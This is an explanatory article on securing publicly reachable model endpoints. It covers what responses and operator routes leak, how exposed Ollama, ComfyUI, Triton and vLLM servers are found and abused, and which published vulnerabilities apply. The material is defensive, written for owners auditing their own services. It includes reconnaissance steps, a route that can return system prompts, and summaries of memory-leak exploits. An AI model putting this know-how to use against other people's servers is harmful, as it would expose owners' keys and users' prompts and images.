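# Publicly reachable machine-learning endpoints: what they leak, what anonymous use costs, and how to control access

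## What a model endpoint is and what can go wrong when anyone can call it

A model endpoint is a network address that accepts a request from a program and returns the output of a machine-learning model, usually within seconds. Endpoints are parts of an application programming interface (API), which *Guidelines for API Protection for Cloud-Native Systems* (Chandramouli and Butcher, 2025) defines as a collection of commands or endpoints through which two pieces of software communicate. The US standards institute NIST published these guidelines and last updated them in March 2026. A server usually offers several endpoints, each at its own path, which engineers call a route.

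Many endpoints accept requests only from programs inside one organization. Others allow anonymous access, which means that anyone on the internet can send a well-formed request and get a response without proving who they are. Strangers may then learn information about people, the training data, the model or the server that the owner never meant to publish. The owner also has to pay for the computing power that every request uses.

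### One request, from caller to model and back

In one hypothetical service, a lender runs a classifier that takes 50 numbers about a loan applicant, such as income, existing debts and months in the current job, and returns the probability that the applicant will default. In another, a software company offers a chat model on its website, and the model's provider bills the company for each token the model reads or writes. A token is a piece of text, often part of a word.

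The 50 numbers are the classifier's features, the usual word for a model's input variables. In the simplest case the classifier is a logistic regression, which works in two steps, as Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* explains. The model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds everything up, together with a constant, to get a raw score:

$$z = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_{50}x_{50} + b$$

It then converts that score to a number between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. A raw score of −1.59 gives a default probability of about 0.17. The model consists of 51 numbers, the 50 weights and the constant.

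To get a prediction, a mortgage broker's program sends the applicant's 50 numbers to the lender in a request over the network. If the lender follows KServe's *Open Inference Protocol (V2 Inference Protocol)*, a common standard for model servers, the request goes to a path such as `v2/models/loan-default/infer` and contains the input's name, its shape (one row of 50), the type of number and the numbers themselves.

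A gateway at the edge of the lender's network receives the request. As Chandramouli and Butcher describe it, the gateway matches the request to the right endpoint, applies that endpoint's policy (checking who is calling, for instance, or how often) and passes the request to a running copy of the service. The server there unpacks the numbers, checks that they have the expected form and passes them to the model, which computes 0.17. The server puts the result in a response and sends it back through the gateway, which may add some lines of its own before the broker's program receives it.

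A chat request takes the same route, except that the model runs again for every token it writes. A long answer therefore costs more to produce than a short one, and the caller has considerable influence over the length.

No step in this path requires the owner to check who is calling. The gateway is optional, and plenty of model servers run without one, such as Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own hardware. The formal API description in Ollama's *Generate a response* has an empty list of required credentials. It gives the server's address as `localhost`, the machine the program runs on. The empty list does little harm as long as only that machine can reach the server.

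### What comes back

In KServe's format, the lender's response contains the model's name, optionally its version, an identifier if the caller supplied one, and the output, 0.17. The output is the answer, and the name and version are prediction metadata, meaning anything that accompanies a prediction besides the answer. The distinction isn't always clear. If brokers need only "approve" or "decline", the 0.17 is also metadata, in this case a confidence score, which is the probability that a model attaches to its answer.

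A chat response contains more information. Suppose the software company puts LiteLLM, a gateway program, in front of an OpenAI account. The table combines the sample response in OpenAI's *Create chat completion* with sample headers from LiteLLM's *Response Headers*. Headers are lines of information sent before the body of a response. The third label, service metadata, covers what a caller can read about the server and its setup.

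| Field | Sample value | Meaning | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| `content` | Hello! How can I assist you today? | The text the model wrote | Answer |
| `finish_reason` | stop | Why the model stopped writing | Prediction metadata |
| `logprobs` | null | Log-probabilities, absent unless the caller asks for them | Prediction metadata |
| `model` | gpt-6.2-astra | The model that wrote the answer | Prediction metadata |
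| `created` | 1741569952 | Time of the response, in seconds since the start of 1970 | Prediction metadata |
| `prompt_tokens` | 19 | Tokens the model read | Prediction metadata |
| `completion_tokens` | 10 | Tokens the model wrote | Prediction metadata |
| `llm_provider-openai-processing-ms` | 256 | Milliseconds OpenAI spent on the request | Prediction metadata |
| `service_tier` | default | The class of pricing and speed | Service metadata |
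| `x-litellm-version` | 1.55.3 | The gateway's software version | Service metadata |
| `x-litellm-model-api-base` | OpenAI's API address | Where the gateway sent the request | Service metadata |
| `x-litellm-attempted-fallbacks` | 1 | How often the gateway tried another deployment | Service metadata |
| `llm_provider-x-ratelimit-limit-requests` | 30000 | The ceiling on requests for the company's account | Service metadata |

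Log-probabilities need a word of explanation. Before a language model writes a token, it gives every candidate a raw score, or logit. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities, and the log-probability of candidate $i$ is the logarithm of the result:

$$\log p_i = z_i - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

A token with a 90% chance has a log-probability of about −0.105. OpenAI's interface can return log-probabilities for up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position in the text.

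Someone who estimates the cost of a chat endpoint from the length of its visible answers can be wrong by a factor of a hundred. Emory's *LLM API Response* (2025) describes a response in which the model's whole answer is "Hello World" but the count of completion tokens is 203. Most of them are presumably reasoning tokens, which the model produces before its answer and which count towards the total but don't appear in the text.

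The OpenAI sample also contains a small, harmless leak. The value of `created` converts to March 10, 2025, when no model called GPT-6.2 Astra existed, so somebody evidently put a new model name into an old example. This is an unintended disclosure, which means information that the owner did not mean to make public but that a caller can infer from the outputs.

A caller can get some metadata without requesting a prediction. Under KServe's protocol, a request to the path `v2` returns the server's name and version, and a request to the model's own path returns the names, types and shapes of its inputs. Before sending any input, a stranger could learn from the lender's server that the model takes 50 numbers. Failed requests can also reveal information. The protocol requires a descriptive error message, and Chandramouli and Butcher warn that error messages often include exact software versions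 and internal system names.

### Three claims from a practitioners' handbook

Equal Experts' *MLOPS Playbook* (2022), a consultancy's handbook on running machine-learning systems in production, lists poor security practices among the pitfalls. Its online page on that pitfall, *Poor security practices*, gives the usual advice about publicly reachable endpoints in three claims, with no evidence or worked case for any of them.

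Equal Experts says a public endpoint may "expose unintended inferences or prediction metadata that you would rather keep private". "Inferences" here evidently means conclusions, the word's ordinary and legal sense. The law firm Crowell & Moring, summarizing an official opinion on California's privacy law, gives "married" and "likely voter" as examples of what a business might infer about a consumer. In machine learning, however, inference is running a trained model on an input, which happens with every request to an endpoint. "Unintended disclosure" is therefore the safer term for revealing such conclusions, with "inference" kept for running the model.

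Equal Experts also say that anonymous access may cause cost problems even where the predictions are safe to publish. The risk depends heavily on the model. The lender's classifier does about 50 multiplications and 50 additions per applicant, so a stranger would have to send an enormous number of requests to raise the bill noticeably. The chat model costs money for every token. Chandramouli and Butcher use the term cost amplification for attacks in which requests cost little to send and much more to answer. They add that organizations adopting AI also commonly run up large unplanned bills by accidentally overusing expensive AI APIs.

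The remaining claim is that the owner can secure a model endpoint with the same mechanisms as any other online service, which in practice means logins, limits and gateways. This seems plausible for costs, since a limit on requests works the same way whatever the server does with them. It is less obvious for disclosure, because a login controls who receives numbers like the 0.17, but a properly registered broker can still work out just as much from ten thousand of them.

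### Four ways to reach an endpoint

"Publicly reachable" covers several situations, and they call for different remedies.

Sometimes an endpoint is open to anyone even though nobody decided to open it. Microsoft (2026) describes kagent, an open-source framework for running AI agents on Kubernetes, a system that manages programs across many machines. By default, kagent cannot be reached from the public internet, but it also has no authentication. That looks tolerable until an administrator exposes it, perhaps to use it from home. Anonymous users can then ask its agents to start malicious programs with high privileges. Ollama's empty list of credentials carries the same risk. Such servers are not hard to find. Markovic (2026) points out in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* that most AI tools share one OpenAI-compatible interface, so a single scanner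 can look for all of them.

Other owners make an endpoint public deliberately. A research group may publish a demonstration, or the lender may want the public to try its classifier before applying for a loan. Closing the endpoint would defeat its purpose, so the owner has to decide which fields to return and how much use to pay for.

A third group of owners would probably not describe their endpoint as public, because they have put a chat box on a web page or in a mobile app and think of the page as the product. But the page works by calling an endpoint, and a visitor can watch the browser make that call and repeat it from a script as often as the server allows. The risk is greater if the page or app contains the API key, the secret string that identifies the paying account. Equal Experts warn that third parties can extract such keys from mobile apps, and OpenAI's *API Overview* tells developers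 never to put a key in browser or app code. Equal Experts suggest placing the model endpoint behind the app's own server, which stores the key. This protects the key but does not by itself restrict use, because the app's server is now an endpoint that strangers can call, and unless it checks who they are, the owner pays for their calls.

Finally, a caller may use a stolen credential to reach a closed endpoint. Underground markets target credentials for language models, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026). LLMJacking is the unauthorized use of someone else's access to a language model. Symantec's researchers, whose work Markovic reports, apply the term to open endpoints as well as stolen keys, and the distinction makes little difference to the person paying the bill.

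For the person securing the endpoint, the difference between two checks that people often confuse matters. Authentication establishes who is calling, and authorization decides what that caller may do. OWASP, a software security nonprofit, stresses in its *Authorization Cheat Sheet* that passing one check does not mean passing the other. The lender might use a key to recognize the broker, then allow the broker to request predictions but not to read the server's metadata. Authentication has to come first, since a server can't look up the permissions of a caller it hasn't identified. An open endpoint skips authentication. A caller with a stolen key appears to pass it, because the key proves only that the caller has the key.

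Authorization can also apply to parts of a response. Chandramouli and Butcher note that a caller may be entitled to a resource but not to every field in it, and give debugging information as an example. Under the same rule, the lender could send "decline" to the broker and keep the 0.17 for its own staff.

### Who may be calling

However they reach the endpoint, most of these callers can choose the input and see the output but cannot see the model's inner workings, which stay on the server. Researchers call this query access or black-box access. Jegorova, Kaul and colleagues (2021), in *Survey*, distinguish two kinds of user with such access. The honest-but-curious user uses the model only as its designers intended, but can still come across information that it leaks in ordinary use. The malevolent user deliberately looks for such information.

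A competitor of the lender might want the model itself. Model extraction means copying a model, or learning its parameters or design, by sending it queries. For the simplest version of the lender's classifier, the target is those 51 numbers. Others may want facts about a person. Membership inference means working out whether a given record was in the training data. If the lender trained its classifier only on past borrowers, a positive result means that the person once had a loan there. Model inversion means reconstructing features of the training data or of a person, such as an income, from the model's outputs.

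Freeloaders want only the model's answers. Markovic lists three attractions of using a stranger's endpoint: the victim pays, the caller stays anonymous, and the provider's bans for abuse fall on the victim's account. Resellers take the same access and sell it to others. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) describes Jet Night, a service that offers an unlimited plan for about $60 a month and that Google believes runs on stolen keys. Its customers may not know whose account they are using.

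The lender and the software company therefore have different people to worry about. Hardly anyone wants free predictions of loan defaults, but a rival lender might well want the model, and a journalist or an ex-husband might want to know about one of the borrowers. The software company didn't build its chat model and has little in it to steal, so it should expect callers who want to use the model at the company's expense.

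## Finding out which endpoints are reachable from the internet

Before deciding who should have access, the lender and the software company each need to find out what strangers can already reach. They shouldn't rely on their own assumptions. Marr's *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves* describes AI tools open to anyone on the internet that their users clearly thought were internal. The owner should therefore check each server's settings for ways an endpoint could be open, then call the endpoint from an outside network to see whether it is.

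### Where each server listens

The first step is to list deployments, including test machines and conference demos. Cloud bills help, because a machine with a graphics processor is expensive enough to be noticeable on them. Public logs of the certificates that authorities issue for web addresses also help. Marr searched those logs for names such as `ai.*` and `llm.*` and found just over 2 million hosts. An owner can run the same search on one company's domain in minutes.

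The next step is to find the address on which each machine's model server listens, which `ss -ltn` shows on Linux. A server on `127.0.0.1` accepts connections only from programs on the same machine, while one on `0.0.0.0` accepts them through every IPv4 address the machine has, including any public one. The IPv6 equivalents are `::1` and `::`. A server on `127.0.0.1` can still be reachable from the internet if a gateway or tunnel on the same machine forwards outside requests to it.

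Sources disagree about whether Ollama is publicly reachable by default. Hou, Han and colleagues (2026) write in *Mapping the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* that it exposes its interface publicly by default. *Silent Brothers*, which the security company SentinelOne's research team, SentinelLABS, published with the scanning company Censys in January 2026, gives the default address as 127.0.0.1, port 11434, which accepts connections only from the same machine.

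SentinelLABS are right that an ordinary Ollama installation accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. Ollama's own API description also gives the address as `localhost`, and opening the server to other machines requires changing the `OLLAMA_HOST` setting. Hou and colleagues seem to have confused listening publicly with having no authentication, which is the default in every Ollama installation.

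Containers are different because each one is a packaged program with its own private network. Nothing outside the container, not even the host machine, can reach a program that listens on 127.0.0.1 inside it, so Ollama's official container image sets `OLLAMA_HOST` to 0.0.0.0. Whether the internet can reach Ollama then depends on how the operator publishes the port. Ollama's standard start command contains `-p 11434:11434`, which opens the port on every address of the host, whereas `-p 127.0.0.1:11434:11434` keeps it local. According to LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (February 2026), most people run Ollama through Docker, the usual container program, with default settings. Hou and colleagues' description is therefore wrong about the program itself but fits many real deployments.

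### How an endpoint becomes public by accident

LeakIX, which runs a search engine for exposed services, describes how people typically expose an endpoint by accident. Someone follows the Ollama quickstart, then sets `OLLAMA_HOST` to 0.0.0.0 so they can use the model from another computer. Ollama shows no warning and the change does what they wanted, so nothing prompts them to check it.

Other services show signs of the same mistake. Hou and colleagues found many public services whose certificates name `localhost`, which suggests that their owners expected only local use. ComfyUI, a program for building image-generation workflows, has a status page that can reveal the command that started it. Among the servers where that page was open, 41% were public because they had been started with the option `--listen 0.0.0.0`.

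Hosting companies also contribute to the exposure. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* (2026) says they sell machines for self-hosted models through tutorials and one-click templates, mostly without the security advice that should come with them. An owner may therefore never have seen the setting that controls whether the endpoint is reachable from the internet.

The database Redis had the same problem, because it used to listen on every address with no password. According to LeakIX, it has refused outside connections since version 3.2 in 2016 unless the owner explicitly configures them. A similar default for machine-learning servers would stop most of the accidents described here, because exposing a server would take two decisions instead of one.

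### Firewalls, cloud permissions and IPv6

A firewall may still block access to a server that listens on `0.0.0.0`. The owner should check the firewall rules at the cloud provider and on the machine for `0.0.0.0/0`, which means any sender. On Linux, Docker writes its own network rules when it publishes a port, and these can bypass the rules an administrator has set with a tool such as `ufw`. The firewall's status page can then list the port as closed even though it is reachable from the internet.

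Hosted services often have no listening address to inspect, and access depends on a permission instead. If the lender runs its classifier on Google's Cloud Run, it can check who holds the invoker role, which allows its holder to call the service. Granting that role to `allUsers` makes the endpoint public. On Amazon's Lambda, a function URL with the authentication type `NONE` is normally also public.

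IPv6 needs a separate check. Home and office routers usually put many IPv4 machines behind one shared address, so outsiders can't connect to them unless someone has forwarded a port. With IPv6, each machine generally has its own public address, and only a firewall blocks outside connections. Cloud firewalls use a separate entry, `::/0`, for all IPv6 addresses, so closing the IPv4 rule leaves the IPv6 rule unchanged.

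It is hard to say how often IPv6 causes such accidents. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checked 281.9 million devices at the edges of networks in 73 countries and regions for seven language-model tools, and confirmed one open Ollama server. But these devices are mainly routers and gateways, which rarely run language models, and the paper warns against reading the result as evidence about the wider IPv6 internet.

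### Calling every route from outside

The outside test needs a network with no special access, such as a phone's mobile connection or a cheap rented server, and a program with no saved credentials. For Ollama, the simplest test is `curl http://your-server-ip:11434/api/tags`, which requests the list of installed models.

The owner should send more than one request, trying the server's domain name, its bare IPv4 address and its IPv6 address, because a gateway may protect only the name. The software company's chat page could require a login while the model server behind it answers anyone who knows the port. The owner should also scan every port. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) reports that over 25% of Ollama servers were not on the default port, and some owners had apparently moved theirs to a neighbouring port, such as 11435, to hide it.

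Then comes every documented route, with the method (GET, POST or DELETE) that the documentation gives. The replies are easy to over-read:

| Reply | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 200 (success) | Something answered without credentials | Whether a model did; the body may be a login page or a canned reply |
| 401 (credentials required) | This route checks callers | Whether the other routes do |
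| 403 (forbidden) | The server refused this request | Whether it would refuse the same request from another network |
| 404 (not found) | The server is reachable | Whether the path is missing, or only the model that the request named |
| Timeout | No answer arrived in time | Whether a firewall dropped the request or the server was slow |

When an endpoint returns HTTP 200, the response body also needs to be checked. Xie and colleagues required three pieces of evidence before they counted a server as exposed: an open port, a reply typical of the software, and a list of models or similar details. The server's owner can also compare that list with the one the server returns to an internal request.

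A 401 response usually means that a stranger can't use the endpoint without credentials. Marr found more than 12,000 reachable copies of Open WebUI, a chat interface often installed with Ollama, and only 24 of them lacked authentication. The rest still accept connections, so a flaw in the login code could expose them all. A 403 response is worth retrying from a different network, because the server may be filtering by address.

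A 404 is the most misleading error. Ollama returns it when a request names a model that isn't installed, after accepting the request without checking who sent it. This gives the owner a safe way to test dangerous routes. If the owner sends a delete request with an invented model name, nothing is deleted, and a reply of "model not found" shows that the request would probably have worked with a real name. A 400, the error for a badly formed request, can mean the same thing if the program checks the form of the input before the credentials.

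A short timeout can also hide an open server. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) timed Ollama's responses so that its decoy server would answer at a believable speed. The paper allowed about three seconds for a short prompt to a loaded model, and another 52 to 54 seconds if the server first had to swap in a different model. A test with a ten-second timeout would record a server that was swapping models as closed.

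### Why the scans disagree

Published counts of exposed Ollama servers range from about a thousand to more than 300,000. Cisco's *Detecting Exposed LLM Servers* (September 2025) reports the lowest count. ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances* (2026) reports the highest, which comes from the security firm Cyera. Trend Micro (2025) published one of the earlier counts, and Elzer and colleagues cite two others, from the search engine Shodan and Xu and colleagues' *Ollama in the Wild* (2026).

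| Source | Date | What was counted | Ollama servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | April 2025 | Entries in a search index | 155,423 |
| Hou and colleagues | April 2025 data | Entries that answered a call | 22,831 |
| Trend Micro | July 2025 | Servers without authentication | over 10,000 |
| Cisco | September 2025 | Results of a Shodan search | over 1,100 |
| Censys | September 2025 | Hosts seen in one day | 21,100 |
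| Censys | September 2025 | The same, without likely decoys | 10,600 |
| SentinelLABS | January 2026 | All hosts seen over 293 days | 175,108 |
| LeakIX | February 2026 | Instances without authentication | 12,269 |
| *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* | April 2026 | Results of a Shodan search | over 25,000 |
| ThaiCERT, from Cyera | May 2026 | "Internet-exposed instances" | over 300,000 |
| Elzer and colleagues, from Shodan | 2026 | Results of a Shodan search | nearly 20,000 |
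| Elzer and colleagues, from Xu and colleagues | 2026 | All endpoints seen over 362 days | 152,137 |

The two long-running studies have large totals because they count every host that was ever open during the study. Of the 175,108 hosts in the SentinelLABS study, 36% appeared exactly once and contributed less than 1% of the observations. Another 13%, about 23,000 hosts, appeared more than 100 times each and contributed nearly 76%. The study made 7.23 million observations, or about 24,700 a day. If the scanner recorded each open host roughly once a day, about 25,000 were open at any one time. The host total may also count some machines twice, since many were on consumer networks, where addresses change.

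Hou and colleagues searched FOFA, an index of internet services, for the typical ports, page titles and headers of 15 programs. They found 320,102 services as of April 20, 2025, nearly half of them Ollama. After checking samples by hand, they estimated that 2.8% of the entries were misidentified, but this figure doesn't measure how many of the services a stranger could use.

A single machine can also host many services. The domain nellasushi.es accounts for 6,206 of the survey's entries, all on two IP addresses. Of these, 3,192 are ComfyUI servers, a fifth of all the ComfyUI servers in the survey. Hou and colleagues suspect automated hosting from templates. Whatever the explanation, it's unlikely that a different person set up each server.

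### A scan that went wrong, and its correction

The same survey shows how a scan can mislead. Hou and colleagues first called the routes of 877 randomly sampled Ollama entries without credentials, and 309 (35.23%) answered. At that rate, about 54,800 of the full 155,423 entries would be open servers.

More than half of the answers were generic text with no real Ollama output. The researchers call these template responses and suspect they come from default configurations, placeholder pages or defences against scanners. After they filtered these out by size and content, 134 hosts (15.28%) remained. When they then called all 155,423 entries, 22,831 (14.69%) answered.

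A larger sample would not have prevented the error. The 95% margin for a proportion $p$ in a sample of $n$ is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

which for 15.28% of 877 hosts is about 2.4 percentage points. The canned replies had shifted the result by 20 points. The raw figure survives in the paper's abstract, where Ollama "responded to over 35% of unauthenticated API requests", so anyone who quotes only the abstract will more than double the number of open servers.

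Decoys cause a similar problem. Over half of the 21,100 hosts Censys found were in one Amazon network, and over 70% of Amazon's hosts ran 49 or more services each. At Hetzner, a German hosting company, no host ran more than 26. A machine that offers dozens of unrelated services is probably a honeypot, a server set up to record what uninvited visitors do. Excluding hosts with more than 45 services halved the count.

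### Listing models and answering a prompt

The strictest test is to send a prompt and see whether a model replies. Censys sent two harmless questions to the 10,600 remaining hosts, and about 1,500 responded to at least one. Marr sent "Hello" to over 5,000 servers that listed a model, and 31% replied. In Hou and colleagues' survey, the text-generation route responded on only 0.19% of hosts.

The last figure almost certainly understates how many models strangers could use. A request for text has to name a model installed on the server. Censys took the names from each server's own list, while Hou and colleagues made only read-only requests. Their results for other routes are also odd. Six routes, for jobs as different as chatting and deleting a model, each responded on between 299 and 312 hosts, which suggests that a few hundred machines give the same reply to every request.

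The true share is probably above Censys's 14% too, because a host may time out while loading a model. If a host returns its model list but fails to answer a prompt, its owner shouldn't assume it is safe.

### How many are open at once

The totals are much closer together when they include only servers that respond at a given moment. Hou and colleagues counted about 23,000 in April 2025, and Censys counted 21,100 that September. Removing decoys lowers the Censys figure to 10,600, close to those of Trend Micro and LeakIX. A reasonable estimate for 2025 and early 2026 is 10,000 to 25,000 open Ollama servers at any one time. Cyera's figure of 300,000 is so much higher that it probably counts index entries, or everything seen over a long period.

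Cisco's count of 1,139 servers is too low. Censys found 10,600 hosts in the same month, even after excluding likely decoys, so Cisco's Shodan search missed about nine in ten. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* repeated that search seven months later and found over 25,000 servers. Better indexing can probably account for most of this 22-fold rise, although the paper argues that it can't explain an increase that large. The number of exposed servers may well have grown, but these two searches don't show how fast.

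For the same reason, an owner who looks up the company's addresses in Shodan and finds nothing has learned very little. The test from outside is much better evidence, but it also shows only what was reachable when it ran. More than a third of the hosts in the SentinelLABS study appeared in only one observation, and an annual check would miss most openings that short. The test is worth repeating on a schedule and after every change to a container, a firewall rule or a cloud permission.

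## Checking what the service tells strangers about itself

Once the owner knows that strangers can reach a server, they should check what those strangers can read there. Besides prediction, most model servers have routes for their operators, which return information such as model lists, hardware status and records of past jobs. When testing these routes from outside, the owner should read each reply in full, because the revealing detail is often a file name or a date halfway down.

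### What each route gives away

A list of models can reveal details about the machine and its owner. Hou and colleagues print one from an open Ollama server, with the name, size and numerical precision of two models and when each last changed. The times end in +08:00, so the machine's clock is probably set to the time in China or Singapore. The owner also appears to have installed the ordinary Llama 3.1 at 9:41 one morning and a version labelled "uncensored" less than two hours later. The program llama.cpp, which also runs language models, can return the path of the model file. In the survey's example the path starts with `/home/llama3/`, so the machine very likely has an account named `llama3`.

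Ollama's route for model details returns a model's settings. It also returns the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's first message, if the owner built one into the model. The software company's system prompt might include its discount rules or the name of an unreleased product. The route won't return the prompt if the company's website sends it with each request instead.

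Ollama's route for running models lists the models in memory and when each will unload. It normally unloads a model after five idle minutes, so that time also shows roughly when somebody last used the model. Hardware status can be even more useful to a freeloader. One ComfyUI server in the survey reported an RTX 4090 graphics card with 24.6 of its 25.4 gigabytes free, so the card was idle. The same reply contained the Python version and the input and output folders.

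Metrics pages contain running totals for monitoring software to read. The metrics page of vLLM, a common server for language models, covers response times, token throughput and resource use, according to Red Hat's *vLLM server arguments*. Many of the totals only go up, so anyone can work out the usage between two readings by subtracting the first from the second. If the software company's page shows 40 million tokens at noon on Monday and 47 million at noon on Tuesday, a competitor can tell that the company's customers used 7 million tokens chatting in those 24 hours.

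A service's documentation pages may also be public. FastAPI, a Python toolkit for building APIs, publishes them by default at `/docs` and `/redoc`, with a machine-readable copy at `/openapi.json`. They normally list every route the developers defined, including any they have forgotten, and the inputs each one expects. The lender's pages could reveal the names of all 50 features. Tools for managing training can reveal more. The security researcher Charan Akiri found that tools left open to the public can expose training datasets and sometimes the raw data behind them, as reported in 404 Media's *Thousands of Internal AI Training Datasets, Tools Exposed to Anyone*.

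An API key doesn't necessarily protect these routes. vLLM's *Security* warns that the program's API key setting protects only paths with certain prefixes, such as `/v1`. The routes that report the software version and the server's load stay open. If the owner has enabled `/tokenizer_info`, that route is open too, and it can reveal the templates that structure a conversation.

### How often the routes answer

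Hou and colleagues measured many of these routes separately. The percentages below are out of all the servers their index search found, which were 155,423 for Ollama and 15,219 for ComfyUI.

| Program | Route | What it returns | Share that answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | `/api/version` | Software version | 14.48% |
| Ollama | `/api/ps` | Running models | 14.40% |
| Ollama | `/api/show` | Details of one model | 9.94% |
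| Ollama | `/api/tags` | List of installed models | 4.50% |
| ComfyUI | `/history` | Past jobs | 10.54% |
| ComfyUI | `/object_info` | Workflow components, with names of model and image files | 10.09% |
| ComfyUI | `/system_stats` | Hardware status | 5.64% |
| ComfyUI | `/extensions` | Installed extensions | 5.35% |
| ComfyUI | `/queue` | Running and waiting jobs | 5.26% |

The Ollama figures look low because most of the indexed servers didn't respond. Of the 22,831 that did, about 99% returned their version, 98% their running models and 68% the details of a model. These are the relevant rates for someone who already has an open server.

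Two of the results are hard to explain. The first is that Ollama servers returned the list of models less than half as often as they returned a model's details. The list should be at least as easy to get, because a request for details has to name a model and a request for the list doesn't. The gap isn't evidence that Ollama protects the list, since Ollama has no login on any route. The second is that the ComfyUI figures conflict with the survey's own total. In that total, only 871 servers (5.72%) responded, but 10.54% for the history route would be about 1,600. Neither number is reliable as an exact count, but both imply many hundreds of open servers.

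The survey counted 15,452 replies for Ollama's model details, which works out to 9.94%. Its text mistakenly gives 14.40%, which is the figure for running models.

### Other people's jobs

The history and queue routes are the worst to leave open because they return other people's inputs and outputs. Most service metadata concerns the owner's machine, so the owner can choose to risk exposing it, but the people who submitted jobs did not agree to have their data exposed.

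Hou and colleagues show a ComfyUI queue with a running job from "admin" on `my_cat.png` and a waiting job from "alice" on `dog.jpg`, each with an identifier for the program that sent it. Someone who reads the queue every few minutes can learn who works on what and when the machine is free. The history goes back further and includes each finished job's settings and the names of the files it produced. A caller can usually use a file's name to fetch the picture through another ComfyUI route.

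If the lender's server kept a similar history, a stranger could read each applicant's 50 numbers and predicted probability of default without needing membership inference or model inversion.

The history that Hou and colleagues print also contains traces of an attack. Somebody had submitted a job with code meant to give an outsider control of the machine. The job failed, and the server stored the error with its stack trace, which lists the program files and lines that were running at the time. One path begins with `/root/`, the home folder of a Linux administrator, which suggests that ComfyUI was running with full privileges. Every later visitor could read all of this. An owner who finds an open history route should check the history for signs of an attack before deleting it.

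### From a file name to a product, and from a version to a flaw

Small details reveal more in combination. Another ComfyUI server in the survey listed a model file whose name contains "Adam-Doll", the Chinese words for "doll" and "blind box", and "3D figurine". A blind box is a collectible toy that buyers can't see until they open the package. The owner is probably designing such toys, or at least making pictures of them. A hobbyist might have downloaded the same file, but if the server's address belongs to a toy company, a competitor has a good idea of what the company is working on. The lender could reveal its plans in the same way by naming a model `loan-default-students-pilot`.

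A stranger can use a version number to find a server's known flaws. Suppose an Ollama server returns version 0.13.5. Looking that up in the public catalogue of software flaws leads to MITRE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), which covers every version before 0.17.1 and describes a way to read the server's memory without logging in. The lookup takes a minute, and a script can do it for thousands of servers. By the entry's version range, all 22,503 Ollama servers whose versions Hou and colleagues collected in 2025 had this flaw. When the entry appeared, anyone who had kept such a list only needed to check which servers had since upgraded.

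### The Ollama memory leak

The security company Cyera discovered the flaw and published it in May 2026. Ollama lets users upload a model file and convert it to a different numerical precision. *Bleeding Llama* (2026) explains that Ollama didn't check the data size listed in the file against the file's real size. If the listed size was too large, Ollama read past the end of the data and copied whatever was next in memory into the new model. The attacker could then have Ollama send the new model to another server, completing the attack in three requests.

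In Cyera's demonstration, the stolen memory contained users' prompts, system prompts and environment variables. Environment variables are settings that a program receives when it starts, and they often include API keys. A system prompt can leak this way even if the details route doesn't return it.

Ollama's fix became public on February 25, 2026, but MITRE didn't publish its entry until May 4, 68 days later. Cyera had warned Ollama that users wouldn't know to update quickly if a release didn't mention the security problem. On April 22, the coordination centre CERT/CC, which had been unable to reach Ollama, published *Ollama GGUF Quantization Remote Memory Leak* (2026). It describes a nearly identical flaw, CVE-2026-5757, and states that no patch is available. The two are probably the same bug, and if so, a fix had already been public for eight weeks. Enginsight's *CVE-2026-5757* lists versions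 up to 0.13.5 as affected, so both entries cover version 0.13.5.

Upgrading to version 0.17.1 or later fixes the leak. Owners who can't upgrade at once should follow MITRE's advice to keep the server on a local address, require a login for creating and sending models, and restrict the machine's outgoing connections. Upgrading can't undo earlier leaks, so Cyera recommends replacing all keys and passwords if the server was reachable from the internet.

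### Error messages that helped attackers

NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server, a program for running many kinds of models, runs Python models in a separate process and exchanges data with it through a region of shared memory. The region has a long random name that outsiders aren't supposed to know. *Breaking NVIDIA Triton*, published by the security company Wiz on August 4, 2025, describes a flaw that began when an oversized request produced an error message containing the full name.

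The name was useful because Triton also lets callers put their own data in a shared memory region instead of sending it over the network. Callers identify the region by name, and Triton didn't check that it was theirs. An attacker who supplied the leaked name could read and change the Python process's private data, and Wiz concluded that this could lead to control of the whole server.

A second team, Ho Xuan Ninh and Tri Dang, reported the same leak to NVIDIA on June 3, 19 days after Wiz did, according to Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Triton Inference Server SharedMemoryManager Error Message Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025). GCVE's *CVE-2025-23320* (2025) lists all versions before 25.07 as affected. Version 25.07 is now only a minimum, because AhnLab's *NVIDIA (Triton Inference Server) Product Security Update Recommendation for August 2026* (2026) reports that NVIDIA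 released another security update for Triton that month.

vLLM had a similar problem with invalid images. Its error message included a memory address, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026). Operating systems place a program's data at random addresses so that attackers can't easily find it. The leaked address cut the number of guesses from 4 billion to about 8, or from roughly $2^{32}$ to $2^3$. Together with a flaw in an image decoder, this could let an attacker run code on the server.

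vLLM's developers fixed the message in version 0.14.1 by removing addresses from errors in four places. They missed others. OSV's *incomplete CVE-2026-22778 fix leaks PIL repr addresses via the Anthropic API router* describes routes that still returned the raw error, and GitLab dates the affected code to as late as May 26, 2026. Version 0.14.1 is therefore not enough, and owners should look for a release that also fixes CVE-2026-54236.

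### Whether hiding details is only obscurity

The FastAPI toolkit's *Conditional OpenAPI* argues that hiding a service's documentation pages adds no security, because the routes still work and any flaw in the code remains. It calls this a form of security through obscurity, which means relying on attackers not knowing how a system works.

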